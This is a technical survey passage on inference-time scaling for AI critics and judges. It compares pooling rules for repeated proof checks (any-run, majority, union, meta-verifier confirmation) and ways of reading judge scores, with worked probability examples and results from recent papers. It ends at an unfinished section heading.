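*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-N selection to critiques of video captions. A critic model writes several corrections of a caption, and a reward model for critiques picks one. The paper reports that this kind of extra computation at inference time improved both captions and the scoring of captions without further human labels.

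They also tested how the quality of critiques affects a model trained on them, which the CriticGPT study didn't do. Experts wrote critiques of captions, and the researchers used a language model to damage the critiques in different ways. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version. BLEU-4 measures how closely a new caption's wording matches a reference caption.

| Critiques in the training data | Caption quality (BLEU-4) | Accuracy in recognising the better caption |
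|---|---|---|
| Original, with a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| With a false point added or swapped in | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| With a necessary correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| With errors named but no fixes | 13.4 | 67.2% |

False points and missing corrections harmed the captions about equally, but false points did more harm to the model's ability to recognise the better caption, with accuracy falling slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. This is a reason to be careful with a high length modifier when critiques will become training data. But Cen and colleagues trained the model directly on the critiques, while OpenAI wanted to help people give better ratings, and a person can reject a false comment before it affects training.

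## Sampling a critic several times and pooling the errors it reports

Force Sampling Beam Search gets a critic to report more errors by extending a single critique. Another approach samples several critiques of the same answer and pools the errors they report. Most research on this approach concerns mathematical proofs, where one serious error invalidates the whole proof.

A critic can miss an error in one run and catch it in the next. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model's solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution first proves that a set can't contain both a nonzero number d and its negative, −d. It later assumes that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could be {1, −2}. A few randomly sampled tokens can determine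 how a critique of this step begins. If it restates the earlier result exactly, it has a good chance of exposing the gap. If it starts with "this follows from the earlier result", it will probably miss the gap, because the critic generates the rest of the critique from that sentence.

### The same seven runs under different rules

Suppose that a critic rejects a flawed proof in 30% of runs and a sound proof in 2%, and that the runs are independent. The table compares one run with seven runs under three pooling rules.

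| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 2% | 0.46 |
| Reject if any run does | 92% | 13% | 0.89 |
| Reject if at least two runs do | 67% | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| Reject if a majority of runs do | 13% | Less than 0.001% | 0.22 |

Under the any-run rule, a flawed proof is accepted only if all seven runs miss the error, which has a probability of 0.7⁷, or 8%. But a sound proof also has to pass all seven runs, and the probability of that is 0.98⁷, or 87%. The last column shows what *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A critic can't score well on it by accepting everything.

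The majority rule does worse than a single run because it needs four of the seven runs to detect an error that only 30% of runs detect. With 15 runs, it would catch just 5% of flawed proofs. If each run detected the error 60% of the time, a majority of seven would catch it 71% of the time. Adding runs makes the majority more likely to return the verdict that single runs give most often, whether or not that verdict is right.

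Some real critics resemble the one in this example. Hard2Verify, a benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, contains 1,860 steps from solutions that models wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians labelled every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

### When the runs share their mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, since every run uses the same model and reads the same proof. Suppose instead that the critic rejects half of the flawed proofs 60% of the time and never rejects the other half. Its false alarms all concern one sound proof in 20, which it misreads 40% of the time. The average rates for a single run are still 30% and 2%, but seven runs now give different results:

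| Rule | Flawed rejected, independent | Flawed rejected, correlated | Sound rejected, independent | Sound rejected, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any run | 92% | 50% | 13% | 5% |
| At least two | 67% | 49% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Majority | 13% | 36% | Less than 0.001% | 1.4% |

Extra runs don't help with errors the critic never detects, so the any-run rule catches only half of the flawed proofs. It also raises fewer false alarms, because the runs repeat the same ones. The two-run rule loses most of its advantage, since a critic that misreads a proof 40% of the time will often misread it twice. Majority voting now does slightly better than a single run. If all seven runs always agreed, every rule would give the same result as one run.

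In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a strong model makes the same mistakes across runs. GPT-5 accepted seven of 48 proofs of two hard USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, though all 48 had critical errors. If every run had an independent 15% chance of accepting each proof, a majority of five runs would accept only about one of the 48. But voting over five runs didn't solve the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct proof for comparison.

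When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different models to choose among proofs, the result was generally no better than using the best model alone, even though different models might seem likely to give more independent verdicts.

### Rejecting a proof after one reported error

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2026), Huang, Tang and colleagues tested three versions of the any-run rule:

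- **Simple.** The critic checks the whole proof n times.
- **Vertical.** The method splits the proof into chunks of at most k lines and runs one check per chunk. Each check includes the whole proof for context, but the prompt asks only about errors in that chunk.
- **Progressive.** The critic first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. The method rejects the proof and stops after any round that finds an error.

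With n rounds, the progressive version makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks. For a 48-line proof and three rounds, that means one check of all 48 lines, two of 24 lines and four of 12 lines. A minimum chunk size prevents the method from splitting short proofs too finely.

The researchers sampled at temperature 1.0 to keep the runs varied. They first compared the any-run rule with majority voting on 300 human-graded IMO-level proofs. Balanced F1 rose steadily with more runs under the any-run rule, but majority voting had almost no effect.

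Majority voting over independent runs usually raises or lowers the detection rate, but it can have no effect if some errors are much easier to spot than others. Suppose the critic catches half of the flawed proofs 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so one run catches 50% overall. A majority of seven runs catches 87% of the first group and 13% of the second, which is still 50% overall. Flagging a proof when any of the seven runs reports an error catches 96%.

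Pandit and colleagues also found no meaningful gain from majority voting over 4 to 16 samples from gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, at its low reasoning setting. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on individual steps from 0.60 to 0.71. They suggest that checking a proof requires working through the steps in order, so several quick checks can't replace a careful one. This may be right, but they pooled the samples only by majority vote, so extra samples might still help under other pooling rules.

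#### What the rule gained and lost

Huang and colleagues used three progressive rounds, with up to seven checks per proof, for most of their comparisons. The results for GPT-5-mini on the 300 proofs were:

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 0.923 | About 0.68 | 0.780 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

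The 0.68 follows from the other two numbers in its row. Progressive checking missed about half as many flawed proofs as a single check, but it also rejected about twice as many proofs the graders had marked correct. Results on the full set of 1,000 proofs were similar.

With GPT-5-mini, progressive checking used 2.4 times as many tokens as a single check, after adjusting for the lower price of input tokens. The simple version with 12 runs used 12 times as many and had a slightly higher balanced F1, at 0.87. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, progressive checking was cheaper than the simple version and slightly more accurate, with a balanced F1 of 0.79 against 0.77. A single check scored 0.52.

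Part of the saving comes from stopping early. The simple version ran all 12 checks in parallel, even on proofs that the first check rejected. Running them one after another and stopping at the first rejection would also save tokens, but sound proofs would take longer to pass.

Checking smaller pieces doesn't always help. Mahdavi and colleagues split proofs into steps and accepted a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often correct, but the method rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell. Each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 30 steps has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a correct proof is rejected 45% of the time. The progressive method makes at most seven checks, and it prompts the critic to accept proofs with only minor, easily fixed errors.

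#### Whether the rejected proofs were really correct

Some of the lost accuracy may come from errors by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the progressive method had rejected but the graders had marked as correct. They sorted the critic's objections into three groups:

| Critic | Proofs reviewed | Baseless objection | Minor error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
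| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The stronger critics often found real errors that the graders had missed, while nearly all of Qwen's objections were baseless. The any-run rule therefore looks safer with a strong critic than the headline scores suggest. With a weak critic, the rule finds real errors but mainly adds false alarms.

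This was a small review by the researchers who proposed the method. They could see the critic's objection, which could have made a minor gap seem more serious. The paper says that most of the disputed rejections by GPT-5-mini and stronger models identified critical errors, but the counts are 10 of 20 for GPT-5-mini and 9 of 20 for GPT-5, so the claim holds only if minor errors are included.

The researchers also used the method to help Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six IMO problems from 2025. The model wrote a proof, checked it and revised it until it passed. By the researchers' own grading, it scored 13 points out of 42 without checks, 17 with 12 simple checks per proof, and 22 with up to 15 progressive checks. The progressive version used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple one. The test had only six problems, and most of the five-point difference came from one, on which the progressive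 version scored 6 and the simple one 2.

### Pooling lists of errors

A critic that reviews a research paper also has to say where the errors are, so each run produces a list. The any-run rule then becomes a union, which keeps every error that appears on at least one list. Suppose a paper contains four errors, and each run reports each of them with a probability of 40%. Each run also reports one false error, and it is different every time. The expected results are:

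| Runs | Real errors found | False errors reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2 | 64% | 56% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 87% | 47% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 8 | 98% | 33% |

The later runs mostly repeat the real errors but keep adding false ones. Barkallah and colleagues found the same general pattern with up to eight runs. Their method works like this:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument.
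2. The model checks each module separately, on the assumption that the earlier results it uses are correct.
3. A separate prompt, called the calibrator, reviews the reported errors, decides which ones count, and locates them in the original proof.
4. The whole process runs several times in parallel, and the method takes the union of the results.

In the baseline for the new method, the same model checks the original proof in one pass. Both methods pooled their runs by taking the union of the errors reported. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini, both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

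A harder test used 100 research papers containing 109 errors in theorems or lemmas that their authors had later corrected. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors and reported several others per paper. Some of the extra reports may be right, because the authors may have disclosed only some of their mistakes, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

The third test used GPT-5.5 on 16 attempts at research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. With one run, the new method found 66% of the errors with 77% precision, and the baseline found 54% with 76% precision. More runs raised the new method's recall to 71% but barely changed the baseline's, evidently because the baseline kept finding the same errors. The new method's gain from extra runs was also small, about one error out of 24, so most of its advantage came from dividing up the proof.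 To save money, the researchers reused one rewritten version of each proof for all the runs, which may have made those runs more alike.

The calibrator was essential. When the researchers kept every error that the module checks reported, without reviewing them, the method did worse than the baseline. Taking the union of several runs can't remove false alarms, so they have to be filtered out before or after the runs are pooled.

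Another filter would keep only errors that at least two runs report. In the example with eight runs, it would keep 3.6 of the four real errors on average and none of the false ones. But real critics do repeat false alarms, and someone has to decide whether two comments describe the same error. Requiring two runs to report the same error is still stricter than counting verdicts, since two runs can reject the same proof for unrelated reasons.

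### Where majority voting helps

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) got better results from majority voting. They trained a critic with 7 billion parameters to examine a maths solution step by step and give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the voting test, they sampled eight critiques at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9.

Voting raised the critic's average F1 across six sets of problems from 67.1 to 70.5. This F1 is also the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, but the critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step. A reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, improved more, from 63.4 to 69.9.

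One likely reason is that many of the errors were easier to find. The tests included school maths problems, where the critic may well have caught a typical error in more than half of its runs.

Voting also works differently when the answer is a step number, because wrong answers tend to be spread over several steps and the right one can win without a majority. Suppose four of eight critiques name step 5, two find no error, one names step 3 and one names step 7. Step 5 wins the vote with only half of the critiques. The any-run rule would reject the solution without locating the error, and taking the earliest reported step would give step 3.

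These results don't conflict, because Yang and colleagues didn't test the any-run rule and Huang and colleagues asked only whether the whole proof was correct. Majority voting is reasonable when the critic has to choose one location and usually finds the error. When the critic only has to judge whether a proof is correct and the errors are hard to find, the evidence for the any-run rule is much stronger.

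### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its 64 checks

Chinese AI company DeepSeek used repeated checks on a much larger scale. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that both writes and checks proofs. Each check summarises the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. On the hardest problems, the model searches for a proof as follows:

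1. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks.
2. The search selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its checks, favouring those that report problems, and the model writes a revised proof for each pair.
4. The revised proofs join the pool, and the search repeats for up to 16 rounds. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

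The search ranks proofs by their average score but stops only when a proof passes every check. Early on, nearly every attempt at a hard problem may fail at least one check, so a rule that rejects a proof for any failure wouldn't distinguish between them. The average still ranks a proof that passes 60 checks above one that passes 20. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that averaging more judgements, up to about 32 per proof, helped them choose the best proof.

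Whether unanimous approval is a sensible requirement depends on how often a single check rejects the proof:

| Chance that one check rejects the proof | Chance of passing 7 checks | Chance of passing 64 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 93% | 53% |
| 2% | 87% | 27% |
| 5% | 70% | 4% |
| 30% | 8% | About 1 in 8 billion |

If a proof is accepted only when the critic approves it in all 64 samples, a critic with a 2% false-alarm rate would reject most sound proofs. The false-alarm rate has to be well below 1% for this rule to work. Even with 64 samples, a flaw that the critic notices only 1% of the time has about an even chance of getting through.

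The search also gives flawed proofs many chances to pass. If a round produced 512 revised proofs, each with a flaw that a single check has a 5% chance of catching, about 19 would pass all 64 checks. As with overoptimisation in best-of-n, the search selects for errors that the critic rarely detects.

The results suggest that this wasn't a serious problem. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the model fully solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but it comes from only 24 problems, including six from a Chinese olympiad.

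#### Checking the reported errors

A critic can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues first trained their critic to match experts' scores, so it could earn full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the error it reported.

They therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the errors reported in a critique exist and whether they justify the score the critic gave. Adding this judgement to the critic's reward raised the average quality of its critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic still scored proofs as accurately as before.

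Shao and colleagues then combined several pooling rules to label new proofs for training. The critic checks each proof n times. When a check reports an error, the meta-verifier assesses the report m times, and the report counts only if a majority of those assessments confirm it. The researchers then look at the checks that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least k of these are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported error is confirmed, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

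Majority voting makes sense at the second stage because it is easier to judge a specific objection than to find an error. Return to the critic that rejects flawed proofs 30% of the time and sound ones 2% of the time, and suppose a single opinion confirms 80% of real errors and 20% of false ones. A majority of five opinions confirms 94% of real errors and 6% of false ones. If one confirmed objection is enough to reject a proof, seven runs compare as follows:

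| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any run | 92% | 13% |
| At least two runs | 67% | 0.8% |
| Any run with a confirmed objection | 90% | 0.8% |

Confirmation removes most false alarms but keeps nearly all the real errors, including those that only one run finds. The example assumes that the opinions are independent and that the objections to the flawed proofs are real. If the meta-verifier misreads a step the same way the critic did, it will confirm the false alarm.

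This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

### How much one rejection should count

The best rule also depends on how many of the proofs are flawed to begin with. In the independent example, a rejection is 15 times as likely for a flawed proof as for a sound one (0.30/0.02), while an acceptance is 0.71 times as likely (0.70/0.98). Multiplying these ratios over seven runs gives the chance that a proof is flawed:

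| Runs that reject the proof | If 10% of proofs are flawed | If 50% are flawed | If 90% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 1% | 9% | 46% |
| 1 of 7 | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 2 of 7 | 82% | 98% | 99.7% |

When most proofs are sound, a proof with one rejection is still probably fine, so it makes sense to wait for a second rejection or confirm the first. One rejection is nearly conclusive when most proofs are flawed, as with attempts at a very hard problem. The number of rejections required can also rise or fall depending on how much harm a false alarm does.

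For hard problems, the greater risk is a flawed proof that passes every check. In the table, when 90% of proofs are flawed, a proof that passes all seven runs still has a 46% chance of being flawed. More independent runs would quickly reduce this risk. But in the correlated example, the chance is 83% after both seven and 64 runs, because the critic never notices the errors in half of the flawed proofs. Finding those errors would require a different critic, a different prompt or another way of dividing up the proof.

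## How decoding changes the scores and preferences a judge gives

A critic of proofs mostly accepts or rejects them, but many judges score answers on a scale or choose the better of two. Decoding affects these scores and choices too.

An ordinary reward model has no decoding step, so it gives the same score every time it runs on the same input. When a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, it samples each token, and a different sentence early in the reasoning can lead to a different score.

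### Three ways to read a score

Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. When it reaches the score token, it has these probabilities:

| Answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |
| B | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.45 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, so they tie. The mean weights each possible score by its probability, so answer A gets 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.65. Answer B's mean is 0.8 higher.

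The third way is to sample several scores for each answer and average them. One sample isn't very reliable here. Two runs on answer A give different scores 54% of the time, and one run on each answer often ends in a tie:

| Runs per answer | B scores higher | Tie | A scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 33% | 3% |
| 2 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |

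If the judge outputs only a score, one run is enough to compute the mean score exactly from the token probabilities, while averaging samples is slower and gives only an estimate. But the exact method is awkward for a score such as 7.5, which usually takes several tokens. Sampling also works when the token probabilities aren't available, because it needs only the judge's text output.

### What greedy decoding loses

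*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judges' greedy scores with the means of their score distributions. It used four judges from 2024 and two sets of answer pairs with known preferences, RewardBench and MT-Bench. A tie counted as half a correct choice. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

These are the RewardBench results for two of the judges, which scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning:

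| Judge | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, mean | Pairs tied under greedy | Mean's accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from ties. GPT-4o ties on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counts as 50% correct. Breaking these ties with the mean gives the right choice 72% of the time, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points.

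When Wang and colleagues changed the scale from 9 levels to 99, GPT-4o's ties under greedy decoding rose from 17% to 20%, perhaps because the model kept choosing the same round numbers. When they instead rounded the mean to the nearest whole score, the finer scale reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

Another method lowers an answer's score when the judge gave some probability to much worse scores. It subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which measures how far scores fall below the mean. In the example, A drops from 3.65 to 3.24 and B from 4.45 to 4.12. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

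### When the judge reasons first

Reasoning changes what the probabilities of the score token mean. If c is one possible piece of reasoning, the overall probability of a score s is

P(s) = Σ P(c) × P(s | c), summed over all possible reasoning

After a judge has written its reasoning c, the token probabilities give only P(s | c), the probability of each score s given that reasoning. Suppose a judge detects an error in an answer in half of its runs and gives a 3, but misses it in the other half and gives an 8. The overall mean is 5.5, but in any single run nearly all the probability will be on 3 or on 8, so the mean of the token probabilities will be close to one of those. Estimating the overall mean requires sampling the reasoning several times.

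Wang and colleagues found that their judges' score distributions narrowed when the judges explained their answers before scoring. GPT-4o's distribution had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one. When the mean of the distribution was used as the score, judges that gave scores did better without explaining first in 30 of 40 comparisons.

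Some small judges still needed reasoning when they had to name the better answer instead of scoring both. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it. Wang and colleagues also used only one greedy piece of reasoning per judgement, so they didn't test whether averaging over several could restore the lost spread.

### Verdicts that change with the order

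Judges that compare two answers in one prompt may favour whichever comes first or second, so the usual precaution is to run the judge in both orders. The next step depends on how one reads the output.

Suppose a judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Greedy decoding picks A in the first order and B in the second, so the verdicts cancel out. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for A, so the judge leans towards A.

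Llama 3.1 8B judged each RewardBench pair in both orders, and each time it wrote its reasoning and could answer "first", "second" or "tie". Combining the two greedy verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict gave 73.1%. On each pair, a correct choice earns only half a point more than a tie, so a gain of 16.4 percentage points suggests that the greedy verdicts had cancelled out on about a third of the pairs or more.

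But the extra winners weren't very certain. Wang and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the preferences, which penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the preference as a number, such as 0.65, gave the same accuracy with less error.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Averaging token probabilities still uses only one piece of reasoning per order. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that varies the reasoning itself. For each set of answers, it works like this:

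1. Shuffle the answers.
2. The judge writes principles for this particular question, such as "the code must handle empty input".
3. It writes a critique of the answers based on those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.
4. Repeat these steps up to 32 times at temperature 0.5, and add up each answer's scores.

With 32 runs, the totals range from 32 to 320, so ties become much less likely. The judge can also apply different principles in different runs, such as focusing on accuracy in one and on whether the answer follows the instructions in another.

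A total also keeps the size of each lead, which a vote discards. This can be a weakness when one run goes badly wrong. Here are four invented runs:

| Run | Score for A | Score for B | Quality of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.1 |

A wins three runs out of four, but B has the higher total, 27 to 24, because the judge misread answer A in run 4. To deal with such runs, Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model, the meta RM, to predict whether a judgement had picked the right answer. Only the half of the judgements with the highest meta RM scores (last column) are kept. Here those are runs 1 and 2, and A wins by 15 to 13.

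An early experiment suggested that such a filter could help. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. When it used only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. That filter used the known answers, which a judge doesn't have in practice, so the meta RM has to predict them.

#### The gains from 32 judgements

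The table gives DeepSeek-GRM's average score across four benchmarks for reward models:

| Judgements | All of them added up | Better half added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled at temperature 0.5 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that totalling 32 judgements improves accuracy over a single sampled judgement by 3.1 points without the filter and 4.9 with it. Compared with greedy decoding, the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points. Without the filter, then, most of the reported gain (2.0 of the 3.1 points) only recovers the accuracy lost by sampling one judgement instead of decoding it greedily.

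Eight filtered judgements did better than 32 unfiltered ones. Using only the judgement that the meta RM rated highest, which is best-of-n applied to judgements, scored 71.5. Adding up the top 8 or top 16 judgements scored 72.7 and 72.8 respectively.

The plain total of 32 judgements also helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. It raised the score on RewardBench from 86.0 to 88.5 but left the score on RMB at 69.0. On PPE Correctness, which pairs right and wrong answers that a program can check, the score rose only from 59.8 to 60.4. A conventional reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model scored 66.7 there in a single pass, so repeated judging evidently couldn't replace what that model had learned about correct answers.

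Liu and colleagues also tested a hybrid called CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a number from it with a separate output layer. Eight runs improved its average only from 68.5 to 68.8, because the numbers hardly varied even though the critiques varied a lot.

### Choosing the judge's temperature

Repeated judging needs some randomness, and two settings can remove nearly all of it. Consider answers A and B again, now with different temperatures for the score token:

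| Setting | Mean for A | Mean for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 3.65 | 4.45 | 0.80 |
| T = 0.5 | 3.66 | 4.40 | 0.74 |
| T = 0.2 | 3.83 | 4.27 | 0.44 |
| T = 0.2, top-p with p = 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.2, the most likely token nearly always has at least 20% of the probability, so top-p sampling with p = 0.2 is almost the same as greedy decoding. The judge writes nearly the same reasoning every time, so running it a hundred times gives little more information than running it once.

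VL-RewardBench, an earlier study of judges for questions about images, used these settings and found that repeated judging didn't help models without special training. In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this result to the settings. Their explanation fits the arithmetic, but their own evidence comes from a different task, judging 1,563 pairs of answers to questions about videos.

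They sampled up to nine judgements per pair at temperature 1.0, swapped the order of the answers in half of them, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose as follows between one judgement and nine:

| Judge | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| R1-Reward, 7B, trained with reinforcement learning | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic, 7B, trained on example judgements | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B, the base model of R1-Reward | 5.5 |
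| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 0.9 |

R1-Reward had the most room to improve, so the first row is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes a judge better suited to repeated sampling. With greedy decoding, it scored 39.0%, against 54.6% for its base model. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of R1-Reward's outputs may have contained no usable verdict. If so, voting helps mainly by replacing failed runs. With up to 21 judgements, R1-Reward and its base model approached a similar maximum, so the training doesn't seem to have raised the accuracy that repeated judging could reach on videos. R1-Reward was trained on images and may do better on those.

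Zhang and colleagues consider a temperature of 1.0 suitable for most of the judges, but it was too high for the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic. At that temperature, voting never reached the accuracy of a single greedy judgement. At 0.5, a vote over nine judgements was more accurate than the greedy one. As in DeepSeek-GRM's results, voting first has to make up for the accuracy each judgement loses to sampling. A useful comparison therefore sets the vote against both a single greedy judgement and a single sampled one.

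How the runs were combined also mattered for MM-RLHF-Reward, a hybrid judge that writes a critique before computing a score. Majority voting didn't improve its accuracy, but adding up the scores from seven runs raised it from 54.5% to 56.5%. A total can reflect small changes in a score that a vote ignores unless they change the winner.

### Averaging the scores of separate answers

When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of judgements grows quickly with the number of candidates. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. A judge that scores each answer separately needs only 16, or 128 if it scores each answer eight times. It also doesn't need to repeat judgements with the order swapped, because it sees one answer at a time.

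*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary comparisons to train a judge that writes a critique and then gives a score from 0 to 10. During training, the judge scores the preferred and the rejected answer four times each. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it exceeds the rejected answer's mean by more than a set margin, and the opposite rule applies to the rejected answer. For example, if the rejected answer scores 5, 6, 7 and 6, its mean is 6. With a margin of zero, a 7 for the preferred answer earns the reward and a 6 doesn't. Training therefore aims to separate the two answers' score distributions.

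At test time, Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and averaged the scores. The results for the 32-billion-parameter version, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1 run | 2 runs | 8 runs | Ties, 1 run | Ties, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 79.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 5.1 | 0.28 |
| JudgeBench | 74.6 | 75.1 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 5.0 | 0.13 |
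| PPE Preference | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 11.3 | 0.89 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 10.4 | 0.73 |

Average accuracy (counting the two PPE tests as one benchmark) rose from 77.2% with one run to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. More than half of the gain came from the second run.

Song and colleagues give the high tie rate as one key reason why averaging worked so well, but averaging must also have reversed some wrong preferences. On PPE Correctness, averaging eight runs removed ties on 9.7% of the pairs. Breaking all of those ties correctly would have added at most 4.8 points, and accuracy rose by 7.3. The reversals make sense if a critique finds a mistake in some runs and misses it in others.

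The gain was much smaller on PPE Preference, which uses votes from people chatting with models. People often disagree about which reply they like better, so some of the remaining error may come from label noise that no judge could predict.

DeepSeek-GRM gained only 0.6 points on PPE Correctness from 32 runs, while IRPM gained 7.3 points from eight. The judges have different base models, training data and scoring methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap, but it does show that the number of runs is a poor predictor of the gain.

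Better scores also seemed to help train a policy. Song and colleagues used IRPM as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. When the reward was the average of four scores, accuracy reached 56.6%. Averaging may help by breaking ties, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. But a judge that writes critiques is slower than a conventional reward model. In a timing comparison, each training step took 210 seconds using IRPM with one score per answer, and 133 seconds using a conventional reward model.

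### Sampling the judge's instructions

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples the judge's instructions, whereas all the methods so far keep the prompt fixed and sample the judgements. Its method, Eval-Skill, uses 100 labelled cases from a subject area to write several sets of instructions, tests each set on those same cases, and keeps the one that makes the judge most accurate. The judge then uses those instructions for every new question in that area, so the search adds no extra judgements later.

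On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers, the instructions raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 57.0% to 70.5%.

Sampling more versions of the instructions didn't always help much, though. In its last stage, Eval-Skill shuffles a set of draft instructions, merges them into several versions, and keeps the best one. Going from 1 version to 32 raised accuracy only from 69.95% to 70.18%. These samples are instructions rather than votes by the judge, so the result doesn't measure the effect of repeated judging. All 32 versions come from the same drafts, so the small gain resembles the gain from near-copies in a beam. Trying more of the basic workflows, which the method deliberately makes different from one another, helped more.

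Instructions can also introduce an error into every judgement. When Yue and colleagues used instructions developed for the Focus part of RewardBench 2 on its Factuality questions, accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower (21% in relative terms) than with no special instructions. Sampling more judgements with those instructions would mostly repeat the same error.

### When extra runs repeat the same bias

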